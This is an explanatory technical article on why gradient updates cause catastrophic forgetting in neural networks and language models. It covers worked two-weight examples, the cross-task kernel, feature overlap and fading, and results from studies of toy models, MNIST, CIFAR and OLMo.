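# Why gradient updates overwrite old representations in large language models

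## What a gradient update changes inside a language model

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses much of its earlier ability after training on new data. It also happens in large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers call further training on a smaller or narrower set of data fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a general model on medical notes, for example, may make it better at medicine but worse at recalling facts it used to get right.

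Training can disrupt old knowledge because a network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights, and training changes those numbers. It is much less clear why a change that stores a new fact should disrupt an old one in a model with billions of weights, or whether the old fact is erased or the model just can't retrieve it.

### The problem before language models

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five learning trials on the new problems, the network's accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by trial 15 it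 was zero. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same sudden loss in a range of other networks. People don't forget this suddenly. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually.

McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suspected that forgetting was caused by the shared weights that also let a network generalise. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued more specifically that it results from overlap between the patterns of internal activity that encode different inputs. A look-up table has no such overlap and never forgets this way, but it can't generalise either. French tested the idea by reducing the overlap in a network with eight input, eight hidden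 and eight output units. He taught it eleven associations and then a twelfth. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average to relearn one of the old associations. When he added a step that concentrated each input's activity in two hidden units, it needed only 53. With four units the benefit disappeared. The network is tiny, but the experiment directly changes the supposed cause of forgetting, which much of the later work does not do. French also stressed that a single new item could destroy everything a network had learned, even when the network was far from its capacity.

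Two other early results matter for language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost, and often found that a network that no longer gave any correct answers could relearn them very quickly. Some of its old knowledge had evidently survived, though later work found cases where more was lost. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared in highly regular domains if the network first trained on a random sample from the domain, because new items then resembled what it had already learned.

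Modern language models still forget, even though they have had far more of this preparation than any network of that period. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace reports of forgetting from image classifiers through reinforcement learning to large language models.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic task is to predict the next token from those before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for this task.

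The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Because the layers add rather than replace, researchers picture the vector as a channel running through the whole model and call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write one layer as two additions:

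h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the attention block, which moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. In "The capital of France is", a head can bring information about France to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

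The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. In its classical form it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ compares the stream with a set of patterns, one per row. The function σ passes on strong matches and suppresses weak ones. Each column of W₂ is a vector that the block adds to the stream in proportion to one match. The block can therefore act as a memory that retrieves content when it matches a pattern, and Barez and colleagues credit feed-forward blocks with much of a model's retrieval of facts. Their equations omit normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters a block.

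After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each vocabulary token's output embedding, a vector stored for that token. This gives each token i a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, giving token i a probability of exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

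### From an error to a change of weights

The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was " Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient update multiplies this list by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights.

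At the output the slopes have a simple form. For the correct token's score the slope is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave it, and for every other token it is that token's own probability. The update therefore pushes the right answer up and pushes each competitor down in proportion to how seriously the model took it. The backpropagation algorithm carries these errors back through the layers. Any weight matrix W that turned an input x into Wx then changes by

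ΔW = −η δxᵀ

where δ is the error that arrives at the matrix's output. Every row of W moves along x, the activity that happened to be present. In practice the update averages over many tokens, and most optimisers rescale it, but this product of an error and an activity pattern is the raw material.

A gradient update can cause forgetting for two reasons. The loss covers only the current training data, so an old fact absent from those data contributes nothing to the gradient, and nothing in the update preserves it. The model also computes its activations from its weights anew for each input, so an update can change the activations for any text that uses the changed weights, including text outside the training data.

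### Features, readouts and circuits

A model's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that encodes it. Researchers break representations down into features, which are properties of the input that the model encodes, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three possible definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean toward the last but warn against settling on a definition too early.

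Most of the work on forgetting at this level assumes that a feature is a direction in the space of activity. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write a layer's activity on input x as

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. The layer encodes the feature along the direction of the feature vector φᵢ, and the length of φᵢ gives the strength of the encoding. A simple model of how later layers recover this information is a readout vector rᵢ such that rᵢ·a(x) ≈ fᵢ(x). Distinguishing φᵢ from rᵢ is useful because an update can create a mismatch between them even when the layer still encodes the feature well.

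There are both architectural and empirical reasons to think that language models encode some concepts as directions in their activity. A network consists mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas an encoding that bends or folds would need several. In older word-embedding models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", although this result has critics. In language models, simple linear classifiers can read many properties from the activity, and adding a single direction to the activity can change behaviour predictably. Barez and colleagues take this evidence as support for the modest claim that some concepts have linear encodings. They also list counterexamples to the strong claim that all concepts do, including features that occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

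A classifier that detects a feature in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks this kind of result near the bottom of its scale of evidence and reserves the upper levels for experiments that change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Popular tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few directions at a time, also deserve some suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

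A layer with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the idea that the model represents the extra features by letting feature vectors overlap. This is plausible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

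Features interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and only the second feature is present. A readout along φ₁ should return 0 but returns 0.6. If features are rarely active together, a later nonlinearity can filter out much of this noise. Masip and colleagues define a feature's allocated capacity as a number from 0 to 1 that measures how exclusively the feature holds its direction.

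Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Its best-known symptom, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise without it. If a set of perpendicular features is rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to a mixture of them.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers usually find a circuit by looking for a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour on test inputs, but Barez and colleagues caution that such a set may miss other pathways that produce the same behaviour. An update can damage a circuit without changing most of it, because one misaligned readout may be enough to disrupt the computation.

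### Two facts in one memory

The smallest memory in which one fact can overwrite another has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂). Its answer to a question is the dot product of w and the question's key, the activity pattern that represents the question (not an attention head's key). The old fact has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the answer 1. The weights w = (1, 0) store this fact because w·k₁ = 1.

The new fact has the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the correct answer −1. Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the keys for the two questions partly overlap. The current weights produce 0.6 for the new question, which is 1.6 too high.

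Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the exact result of training a linear model like this one on a single example until it fits. The weights move by the remaining error times the key, divided by the key's squared length, which here is 1:

w = (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The new question now gets 0.04 × 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.8 = −1, as it should. The old question gets 0.04.

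The old answer fell by 0.96, which is the correction (1.6) multiplied by the overlap between the keys (0.6). If the keys had been at right angles, their overlap would have been zero and the old answer would not have changed, because an update only overwrites answers whose keys overlap with its own.

A gradient update can overwrite an old fact even when the same weights could fit both facts. Here, the weights (1, −2) give 1 for the old question and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for the new one, as required. Training on the new fact didn't reach this joint solution because gradient descent in a linear model ends at the nearest weights that fit the current data. Those were 1.6 away, while the joint solution was 2 away. The step that damaged the old answer still brought the weights closer to the joint solution, from a distance of 2 to 1.2. If training now alternates between the facts, the old answer is 0.04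 after the first round on the new fact, 0.65 after the second and 0.88 after the third. Evron and colleagues prove that for any two jointly solvable tasks in this linear setting, such alternation drives forgetting to zero.

They also find that a single pass through both tasks causes no forgetting for any set of jointly solvable answers only if the angles between the tasks' inputs are all 0 or 90 degrees, and that angles in between cause the most forgetting. That result holds the size of the joint solution fixed. In the two-fact memory, where the answers are fixed at 1 and −1, forgetting keeps growing as the keys become more alike, because producing opposite answers to nearly identical questions requires ever larger weights. So forgetting can peak at moderate similarity or keep rising with similarity, depending on whether the size of the joint solution or the answers are held fixed.

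A transformer is very different from this memory. Its keys are learned during training and change as the weights change, and its outputs pass through normalisation and a softmax. Still, Palit and colleagues model factual recall in language models as this kind of memory, with the subject of a fact as the key and the answer as the value.

### Changed weights, lost information and necessary loss

Discussions of forgetting often conflate three questions that have separate answers in the two-weight memory: where the weights changed, what information was lost, and whether the loss was necessary.

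The first weight changed by 0.96 and the second by 1.28. Only the smaller change damaged the old fact, because the second weight is multiplied by zero when the input is k₁ = (1, 0). Looking for the weight that changed most would therefore have misidentified the source of the damage.

The old fact is still stored after the update, even though the old question now gets 0.04 instead of 1 and a test of the memory would record the fact as forgotten. The query (1, −0.75) still recovers it from the same weights, giving 0.04 + 0.96 = 1. This query is at right angles to k₂, so training on the new fact could not affect its result, and it would have returned the old answer whatever that answer had been. In a language model, this failure of the usual query while the fact remains stored is called spurious forgetting. If the second weight had already held another old fact, only one combination of the two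 old answers would survive the step, and no query could recover both.

The old fact did not have to be lost, because the weights (1, −2) store both facts. An update that took k₁ into account could have reached them by leaving the first weight unchanged and lowering the second by 2. Training on the new fact alone doesn't use k₁, so it made a smaller change that fit only the new fact. With a third independent fact, two weights generally cannot fit all three, whatever the training method.

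## When a step on new data changes old answers

In the two-fact memory, the old answer changed by the size of the correction multiplied by the overlap between the two keys. A similar rule holds for a small gradient update in any network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. In a deep network, the overlap is between the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights.

### The cross-task kernel

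Let f(x) be the network's output on an input x. For now the output is a single number. The network trains on a new input x_new whose correct answer is y_new, with the squared loss ½(f(x_new) − y_new)². The gradient of this loss is the error e = f(x_new) − y_new times ∇f(x_new), the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. One update therefore changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η e ∇f(x_new)

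If the change is small, the output on an old input moves by about ∇f(x_old)·Δθ. Substituting the update gives

Δf(x_old) ≈ −η K e, where K = ∇f(x_old)·∇f(x_new)

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel, or the cross-task kernel when the two inputs come from different tasks. K is large and positive when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction. In the two-fact memory, the output is w·k, so its gradient is the key, and K = k₁·k₂ = 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, the rule gives exactly the earlier change of −0.96 because the memory is linear.

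In a deep network, each weight matrix adds a term to K. For a single token position, that term is (x_old·x_new)(s_old·s_new), where x is now the activity entering the matrix and s is the sensitivity of the final output to the matrix's output. French explained forgetting by overlap in activity, which is only the first factor. Two inputs can produce almost the same activity at a layer without interfering there if s_old and s_new are perpendicular, because the second factor is then zero.

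A language model has many output scores rather than one. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the matching rule for classifiers with a softmax:

Δ log p(x_old) ≈ −η A K G

G is the error in the predicted probabilities on the new example. K becomes a table with one entry for each pair of outputs. The matrix A subtracts the probability-weighted average from the score changes, because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The neglected terms shrink with the square of the learning rate. In Ren's demonstration on handwritten digits, one update on a "4" changed the prediction for a "9" much more than the prediction for a "0", and made the network more likely to label the "9" as a "4".

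### When a change is damage

A changed output can be better or worse than before. To first order, a gradient step on new data changes the old loss by −η times the dot product of the old and new loss gradients, where η is the learning rate. The step lowers the old loss if the dot product is positive, raises it if the dot product is negative, and has no first-order effect if it is zero. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the positive case transfer between two examples and the negative case interference.

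The gradients of unrelated tasks should have a dot product near zero, but they don't always. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) gives a case study in which attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention, cause unnecessary interference between tasks.

The dot product of the old and new loss gradients is easy to confuse with the kernel K. For the squared loss, it equals the old error times K times the new error, so its sign depends on both errors. It is zero when the network has learned the old fact perfectly, because the old error is then zero. In the two-fact memory, the dot product was zero before the step, yet the step raised the old loss from 0 to 0.46, entirely through the second-order term. A zero dot product therefore doesn't mean that a step will preserve well-learned knowledge. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A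 Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, noticed the same problem in a projection method based on loss gradients, which gives well-learned tasks the least weight.

The softmax can also make a model lose old answers. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines how training on one response changes a language model's other responses. It describes a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. If this training runs for too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely.

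Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an update pushes the third one down. Reversing the usual gradient at the output, with a step size of 1, changes the three scores by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second answer becomes less likely even though its score rises, because the leading answer's score rises more.

Ren and Sutherland also suggest that fine-tuning may lead a model to answer question A with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B. They present this as a hypothetical explanation of some hallucinations. It would be a direct example of training on a new answer changing the answer to an old question.

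### Predicting the forgetting from a whole training run

The kernel rule covers one step, but it extends easily to a full run if the kernel stays constant, because the network then behaves like a linear model. Doan and colleagues used this assumption to express forgetting through an overlap matrix between tasks. The singular values of the matrix are the cosines of the angles between the two tasks' gradient subspaces, and small angles mean a high risk of forgetting. Forgetting also depends on the old model's errors on the new task. If the model already predicts the new task perfectly, it doesn't change and so forgets nothing. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) shows, in a related kernel model, that with enough training samples a second task can worsen performance on the first even when the correct answers for the two tasks are very similar.

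Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, use a closely related formula to predict the change in every old output before training on the new task begins:

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

Here A is the old task, B is the new one, and r_B lists the errors on B before training. λ sets the strength of an optional pull toward the old weights. Training on one new example also changes the outputs for the others, so the formula uses the inverse of K_BB to calculate how much correction each must contribute for all of them to fit. K_AB then converts those corrections into changes in the old outputs. For the two-fact memory with λ = 0, the formula agrees with the one-step rule.

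The derivation assumes a squared loss and training until convergence. It is exact when the model is linear in the weights it trains, as with a linear output layer on top of a frozen network. Hidekel and Raviv tested that case on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks. With a frozen vision transformer, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was about 0.000006 below 1. With an older ResNet-18 it was 0.006 below 1, which they attribute to incomplete convergence. This agreement mostly confirms the algebra, since the trained part of the model is linear. The small networks they trained from scratch on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, are a more informative test, and the similarity exceeded 0.99 for those too.

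Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size. Hidekel and Raviv used the overall size of K_AB to predict how much a network would forget. Its rank correlation with actual forgetting was 0.88 on MNIST but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They suspect the convolutional network they used for CIFAR-10 departs further from the linear regime.

### Forgetting in a few directions

Hidekel and Raviv's paper describes the structure of the predicted change using the eigenmodes of K_AA, the kernel among the old outputs. Each eigenmode is a pattern in which many old outputs move together, and its eigenvalue measures how easily changes in the weights produce that pattern. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, one to six modes accounted for 50–90% of the squared change in old outputs.

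Some of this concentration is expected, because K_AA has only a few large eigenvalues. To test whether that fully explained it, Hidekel and Raviv kept the same kernels but replaced the new task's errors with random errors of equal total size. They measured concentration with the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of modes that share the change. The ratio was 1.6 for real forgetting on MNIST and 123 for the random errors, so concentration also depends strongly on the structure of the new errors.

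The control gives weaker evidence about what that structure is. Real errors share a pattern that random errors lack, because every image of a new class needs a higher score for that class. The dominant mode may largely be a general rise in the scores of the new classes. In a related test on MNIST, unprotected training led the network to assign every old digit to one of the new classes, which fits this reading.

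For a frozen network with a linear output layer, the kernel splits into identical copies, one for each output class. If the features of the old images have an effective rank of k_G, the number of vulnerable directions is then about

k* ≈ C × k_G

where C is the number of classes. Hidekel and Raviv measured values of k_G between about 2 and 3, and they use a range of 1 to 5 for the rule. Ten classes therefore give 10–50 vulnerable directions. A single new task can disturb far fewer, so the rule doesn't contradict the one to six modes above. Taken literally, it would give a language model with 50,000 vocabulary tokens and a k_G of 2 about 100,000 vulnerable directions, which is low-rank only relative to an enormous output space. The softmax also couples the outputs, so the rule is at best approximate there.

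Their spectral regulariser uses this structure to reduce forgetting. After each task it stores the network's outputs on a few old inputs, finds the leading eigenmodes, and penalises later movement along them but not in other directions. They compared it with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and with learning without forgetting, which penalises any movement of the old outputs. The table gives results after five tasks with one output layer for all classes. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a task, in percentage points.

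| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST forgetting | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7% | 99.6 | 17.5% | 85.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 19.8% | 99.5 | 18.7% | 88.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 80.3% | 23.9 | 29.0% | 77.4 |
| Spectral regulariser | 77.9% | 11.3 | 32.0% | 51.6 |

On MNIST, the network forgot less with the spectral regulariser than with Learning without Forgetting but ended with slightly lower accuracy, so it must have learned the new tasks less well. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the spectral regulariser still forgot more than half of what it had learned. The regulariser's advantage also depends on the set-up. When each task had its own output layer, elastic weight consolidation reached 88.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.3% for the best spectral version.

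Elastic weight consolidation failed with the shared output layer even though it identified the right weights. Its importance scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with each weight's influence on the vulnerable modes. But it penalizes changes to each weight separately, while protecting an old output requires constraining a particular combination of weights.

### Where the linear approximation fails

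The kernel formula can fail to predict forgetting even in a network with three weights. Let the output be a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with a = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 at the start. The network correctly outputs 1 for the old input (1, 0), but it outputs 0 for the new input (0, 1), where the target is −1. The kernel between the two inputs is initially zero because no weight affects both outputs, so the formula predicts no forgetting. Training on the new input first lowers b₂. Once b₂ is negative, the kernel is no longer zero because a affects both outputs, and raising a brings the new output closer to −1. With very small steps, training ends at a ≈ 1.27 and b₂ ≈ −0.79, and the old output has risen from 1 to 1.27.

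Hidekel and Raviv acknowledge that their formula captures only the linear part of forgetting in full fine-tuning, because the lower layers change and the kernel changes with them. They also say their exact theory does not cover instruction tuning of language models, and none of their experiments uses a language model.

Evidence is mixed on how closely fine-tuning follows a linear approximation in practice. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the approximation in pretrained language models. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note that it failed in some earlier results. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On a sentiment task, the predictions of the real and linearised models differed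 by a KL divergence of 0.54, where zero means identical predictions. A strong pull toward the original weights reduced this to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two points. These comparisons used the new task, so they don't show how well a linear model predicts changes in old answers.

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, separately on each of 85 new tasks. They measured forgetting as how much worse each resulting model predicted documents from the original training data. The dot product of the old and new loss gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with forgetting. Replacing the new gradient with the actual change in weights gave a correlation of −0.003. Changes in the new gradient's direction during training are unlikely to explain this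 second result, because the weight change already includes every step. Curvature in the old loss is a plausible cause, as in the two-fact memory. The full output kernel might still predict forgetting better, but these results are evidence against using simple gradient alignment to predict it in large models.

Forgetting in these models was still quite regular. Jin and Ren arranged it in a table of tasks by documents and found that a rank-one approximation explained more than half the variance. This approximation estimates how much each task makes the model forget each document by multiplying one number for the task's strength by one for the document's fragility. Much of the forgetting therefore affected the same documents whatever the model was learning, as a shift common to all old knowledge might do. Hidekel and Raviv's low-rank result concerns patterns across outputs for one pair of tasks,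 so neither result confirms the other.

Where the kernel account can't predict changes exactly, a weaker version of it may still hold. Ren assumes only that the ranking of how strongly examples influence one another stays fairly stable. In his digit experiment, the ranking was fairly stable for most of training, although the kernel's size changed a lot. Checking this in a large language model takes a lot of computing resources. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models but considers only the first token of a response and approximates the kernel to save memory.

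### From outputs to features

Even an exact kernel would not identify the features or circuits behind a changed answer, because it sums contributions from all the weights. Splitting the sum by layer can locate a large contribution, but large contributions of opposite sign may cancel and leave the output unchanged even when the internal computation changes considerably. A weakened feature vector, a misaligned readout and a stronger competing answer can all produce the same drop in an old answer's probability.

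The kernel also describes only one question at a time. In the two-fact memory, the kernel for the usual question doesn't show that another query still recovers the old answer. This limitation matters in trained models too, because *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that outputs can change quickly while the underlying representations persist.

The derivation also works when f is an activation inside the network, because activations depend on the weights too, and Ren extends the analysis to hidden representations. When f is a readout r·a(x), the same rule gives the first-order change in how strongly a later layer detects a feature. Researchers still have to choose which feature to follow, and the feature's direction may change during training.

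## How training moves, shrinks and overlaps feature directions

Masip and colleagues built a framework for tracking individual features through training. It starts from the fact that an update can change a feature vector only by rotating it or changing its length.

### Overlap, fading and mismatch

When a feature vector rotates toward another, the two overlap more, and a readout of either feature picks up more of the other. When a vector gets shorter, the feature fades, meaning its presence changes the layer's activity less. Readout mismatch occurs when a vector has changed but later layers still read it using the old direction or strength.

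Overlap and fading both show up in a feature's allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features in the layer, including i itself. With only two features, the formula gives these values:

| The two feature vectors | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both of length 1, cosine 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of length 1, cosine 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| First vector halved, cosine 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

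In the last row, the second feature gains capacity although its own vector hasn't changed. Fading reduces a feature's capacity only when its vector overlaps with another. If two vectors are perpendicular, halving one leaves its C at 1, and a later layer could compensate by doubling its readout of that feature.

Contrary to what Masip and colleagues say, later layers can sometimes recover lost capacity, and a perfect linear readout doesn't require a feature vector perpendicular to all the others. In the last row of the table, φ₁ = (0.5, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The readout (2, −1.5) returns exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, even though C₁ is only 0.41. This readout has to be longer, so it amplifies any noise in the activity. A perfect linear readout is impossible only when some weighted sum of the other features' vectors equals φ₁, which is common once a layer has more features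 than dimensions. C measures how well a readout along the feature's own direction works. A low value is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that information is gone.

### What a new task does to an old feature

To find out when gradient descent causes these changes, Masip and colleagues analyse a small network they call the feature-reader model. Its input is a list of non-negative feature strengths fᵢ(x). These strengths determine the activity a(x) through the same sum of feature vectors as before, and each task's readout w gives the prediction ŷ(x) = w·a(x).

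Training changes both the feature vectors and w. With the squared loss, a step on the new task moves feature i by an average of

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼΣᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the new task's readout uses feature j. Σᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the new data, so it is large when features i and j are often active together. βᵢ is the average of y·fᵢ, where y is the correct answer, and measures how well feature i predicts y. The sum over j reflects what the model currently predicts when feature i is present, and βᵢ reflects what it should predict.

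The bracket is therefore the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ, the error multiplied by the feature's activity. The update follows the same rule, ΔW = −η δxᵀ, applied to one column of the encoder. A feature vector always moves along the new task's readout, by an amount that depends on the error when the feature is active. The readout also moves, along a weighted sum of the active features' vectors.

A single feature is enough to show the main outcomes. Suppose φ = (1, 0) and the old task's readout is also (1, 0), so the old task reads a value of 1. The new task has the readout (0.6, 0.8), and the feature is fully active throughout its data. If training changes only φ, and continues until the new answer is right, the result depends on what the new task wants from the feature:

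| Role in the new task | Target | New φ | Length | Old task now reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | −1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Same | 1 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 |

A feature with the opposite role follows the same arithmetic as the two-fact memory, with the feature vector in place of the weights. The vector turns by almost 90 degrees and gets longer. There is no other feature to overlap with, so C stays at 1 and readout mismatch alone makes the old task fail. An irrelevant feature shrinks because training removes the part of its vector that lies along the new readout. Even a feature with the same role causes an error, because its vector grows and the old readout overshoots.

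An old feature is safest when it is absent from the new task, because its activation fᵢ is then always zero, and so is the gradient on its vector. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can still make the feature fade. The gradient is largest when both tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk, because keeping it does not lower the new loss.

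### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

Very different tasks use different features, and very similar tasks use the same features in the same way. Tasks of intermediate similarity share features but use them differently, so this account predicts that they cause the most forgetting. Several earlier studies had observed that pattern.

Masip and colleagues tested the prediction with a version of the model that fits 80 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how many features the tasks shared and how far the tasks agreed about the features' roles. Forgetting, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was near zero when the tasks shared no features. When they shared all of them, it was 0.33 for opposite roles, 0.36 for unrelated roles and 0.21 for identical roles. The gap between 0.33 and 0.36 is small, so the experiment supports the benefit of agreement better than it supports a peak at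 unrelated roles. Forgetting rises as tasks share more features but mostly falls as they agree more about roles. Whether a real pair of tasks shows a peak depends on how these two kinds of similarity change together, much as the peak in linear regression depended on what was held fixed.

In the same experiment, how much of the loss came from mismatch depended on the features' roles. With identical roles, feature vectors grew by about 44% and the old readouts overshot, but linear probes of the activity showed almost no loss. With opposite roles, the vectors grew by the same amount and capacity rose, yet probe accuracy still fell by 0.16. Masip and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the features are packed, which can make the information an old task needs harder to extract even as capacity rises. For example, an old task may have relied on two features pointing in opposite directions,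 and no linear readout can restore that arrangement once they point the same way.

### More readouts and more layers

In the main toy experiment, the model learned five tasks in a row. In one version, every feature was active in every task, but each task's answer depended only on its own features. The model forgot more in this version than when the tasks had separate features, and the old features both faded and overlapped more. Adding readouts made this worse.

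The table above suggests why. The irrelevant feature ended up perpendicular to the new readout, where it was safe from further change. If the new task had a second, independent readout that also had to output zero for this feature, no safe direction would remain in two dimensions and the vector would shrink to nothing. In general, p independent readouts leave at most m − p safe dimensions out of m. Safe directions may be scarce in a transformer's residual stream, because every attention head and feed-forward neuron in the later layers reads from it, but the toy experiments don't measure this.

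Masip and colleagues found that adding linear layers to the encoder did even more damage, although the deeper model could compute nothing new. The old features lost nearly all their capacity when features were shared. They lost little with separate features, but the model still forgot, apparently because the vectors grew and the old readouts produced values that were too large.

The second result means that the best case does not hold in a deep network, because a feature's absence from the new data protects only the weights that no other feature uses. In a two-layer encoder, the vector of feature i, φᵢ, is W₂ times column i of W₁. If the feature is absent from the new task, its column of W₁ gets no gradient. But the new task's features also pass through W₂, so training changes W₂ and therefore moves φᵢ. The three-weight network in which the kernel started at zero failed in the same way.

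Forgetting also depends on whether tasks share outputs. In the toy experiments, each task has its own readouts, but a language model uses one vocabulary for everything. Masip and colleagues show that with shared outputs, training on new classes adds a force that pushes active features away from the readouts of old classes, because an old class is always the wrong answer during that training. With squared loss, this force depends on the raw scores. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, it almost vanishes when the model is confident that the old class is wrong, so they suggest that this loss may cause milder forgetting.

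### Fading in a small vision transformer

Nobody knows a trained network's true features in advance, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from several models at once. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths shared by all the models, then rebuilds each model's activity from that list and that model's own set of vectors. Comparing a feature's vectors across the models shows how its encoding has changed.

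They applied it to a vision transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. The first task was to tell dogs from trucks, and the second was to tell cats from automobiles. Each task had its own output layer. For each task, they tracked the five most important features in the penultimate layer, averaging over four training runs.

Accuracy on old tasks fell, but overlap between the important features stayed roughly constant. The feature vectors changed in length instead, growing while the model trained on the task that needed them and shrinking afterwards. Weight decay can't have caused the shrinkage, because the training didn't use it. The features remained active in later tasks but predicted different things, which is the dangerous case in the toy model.

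Masip and colleagues tested whether readout mismatch could explain the loss by rebuilding each old task's classifier from the features' current vectors, weighting each feature by its original importance. This restored accuracy on task 1 but improved the other tasks only slightly. Task 1 was probably recoverable because it shares features with task 2, which also separates an animal from a vehicle. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

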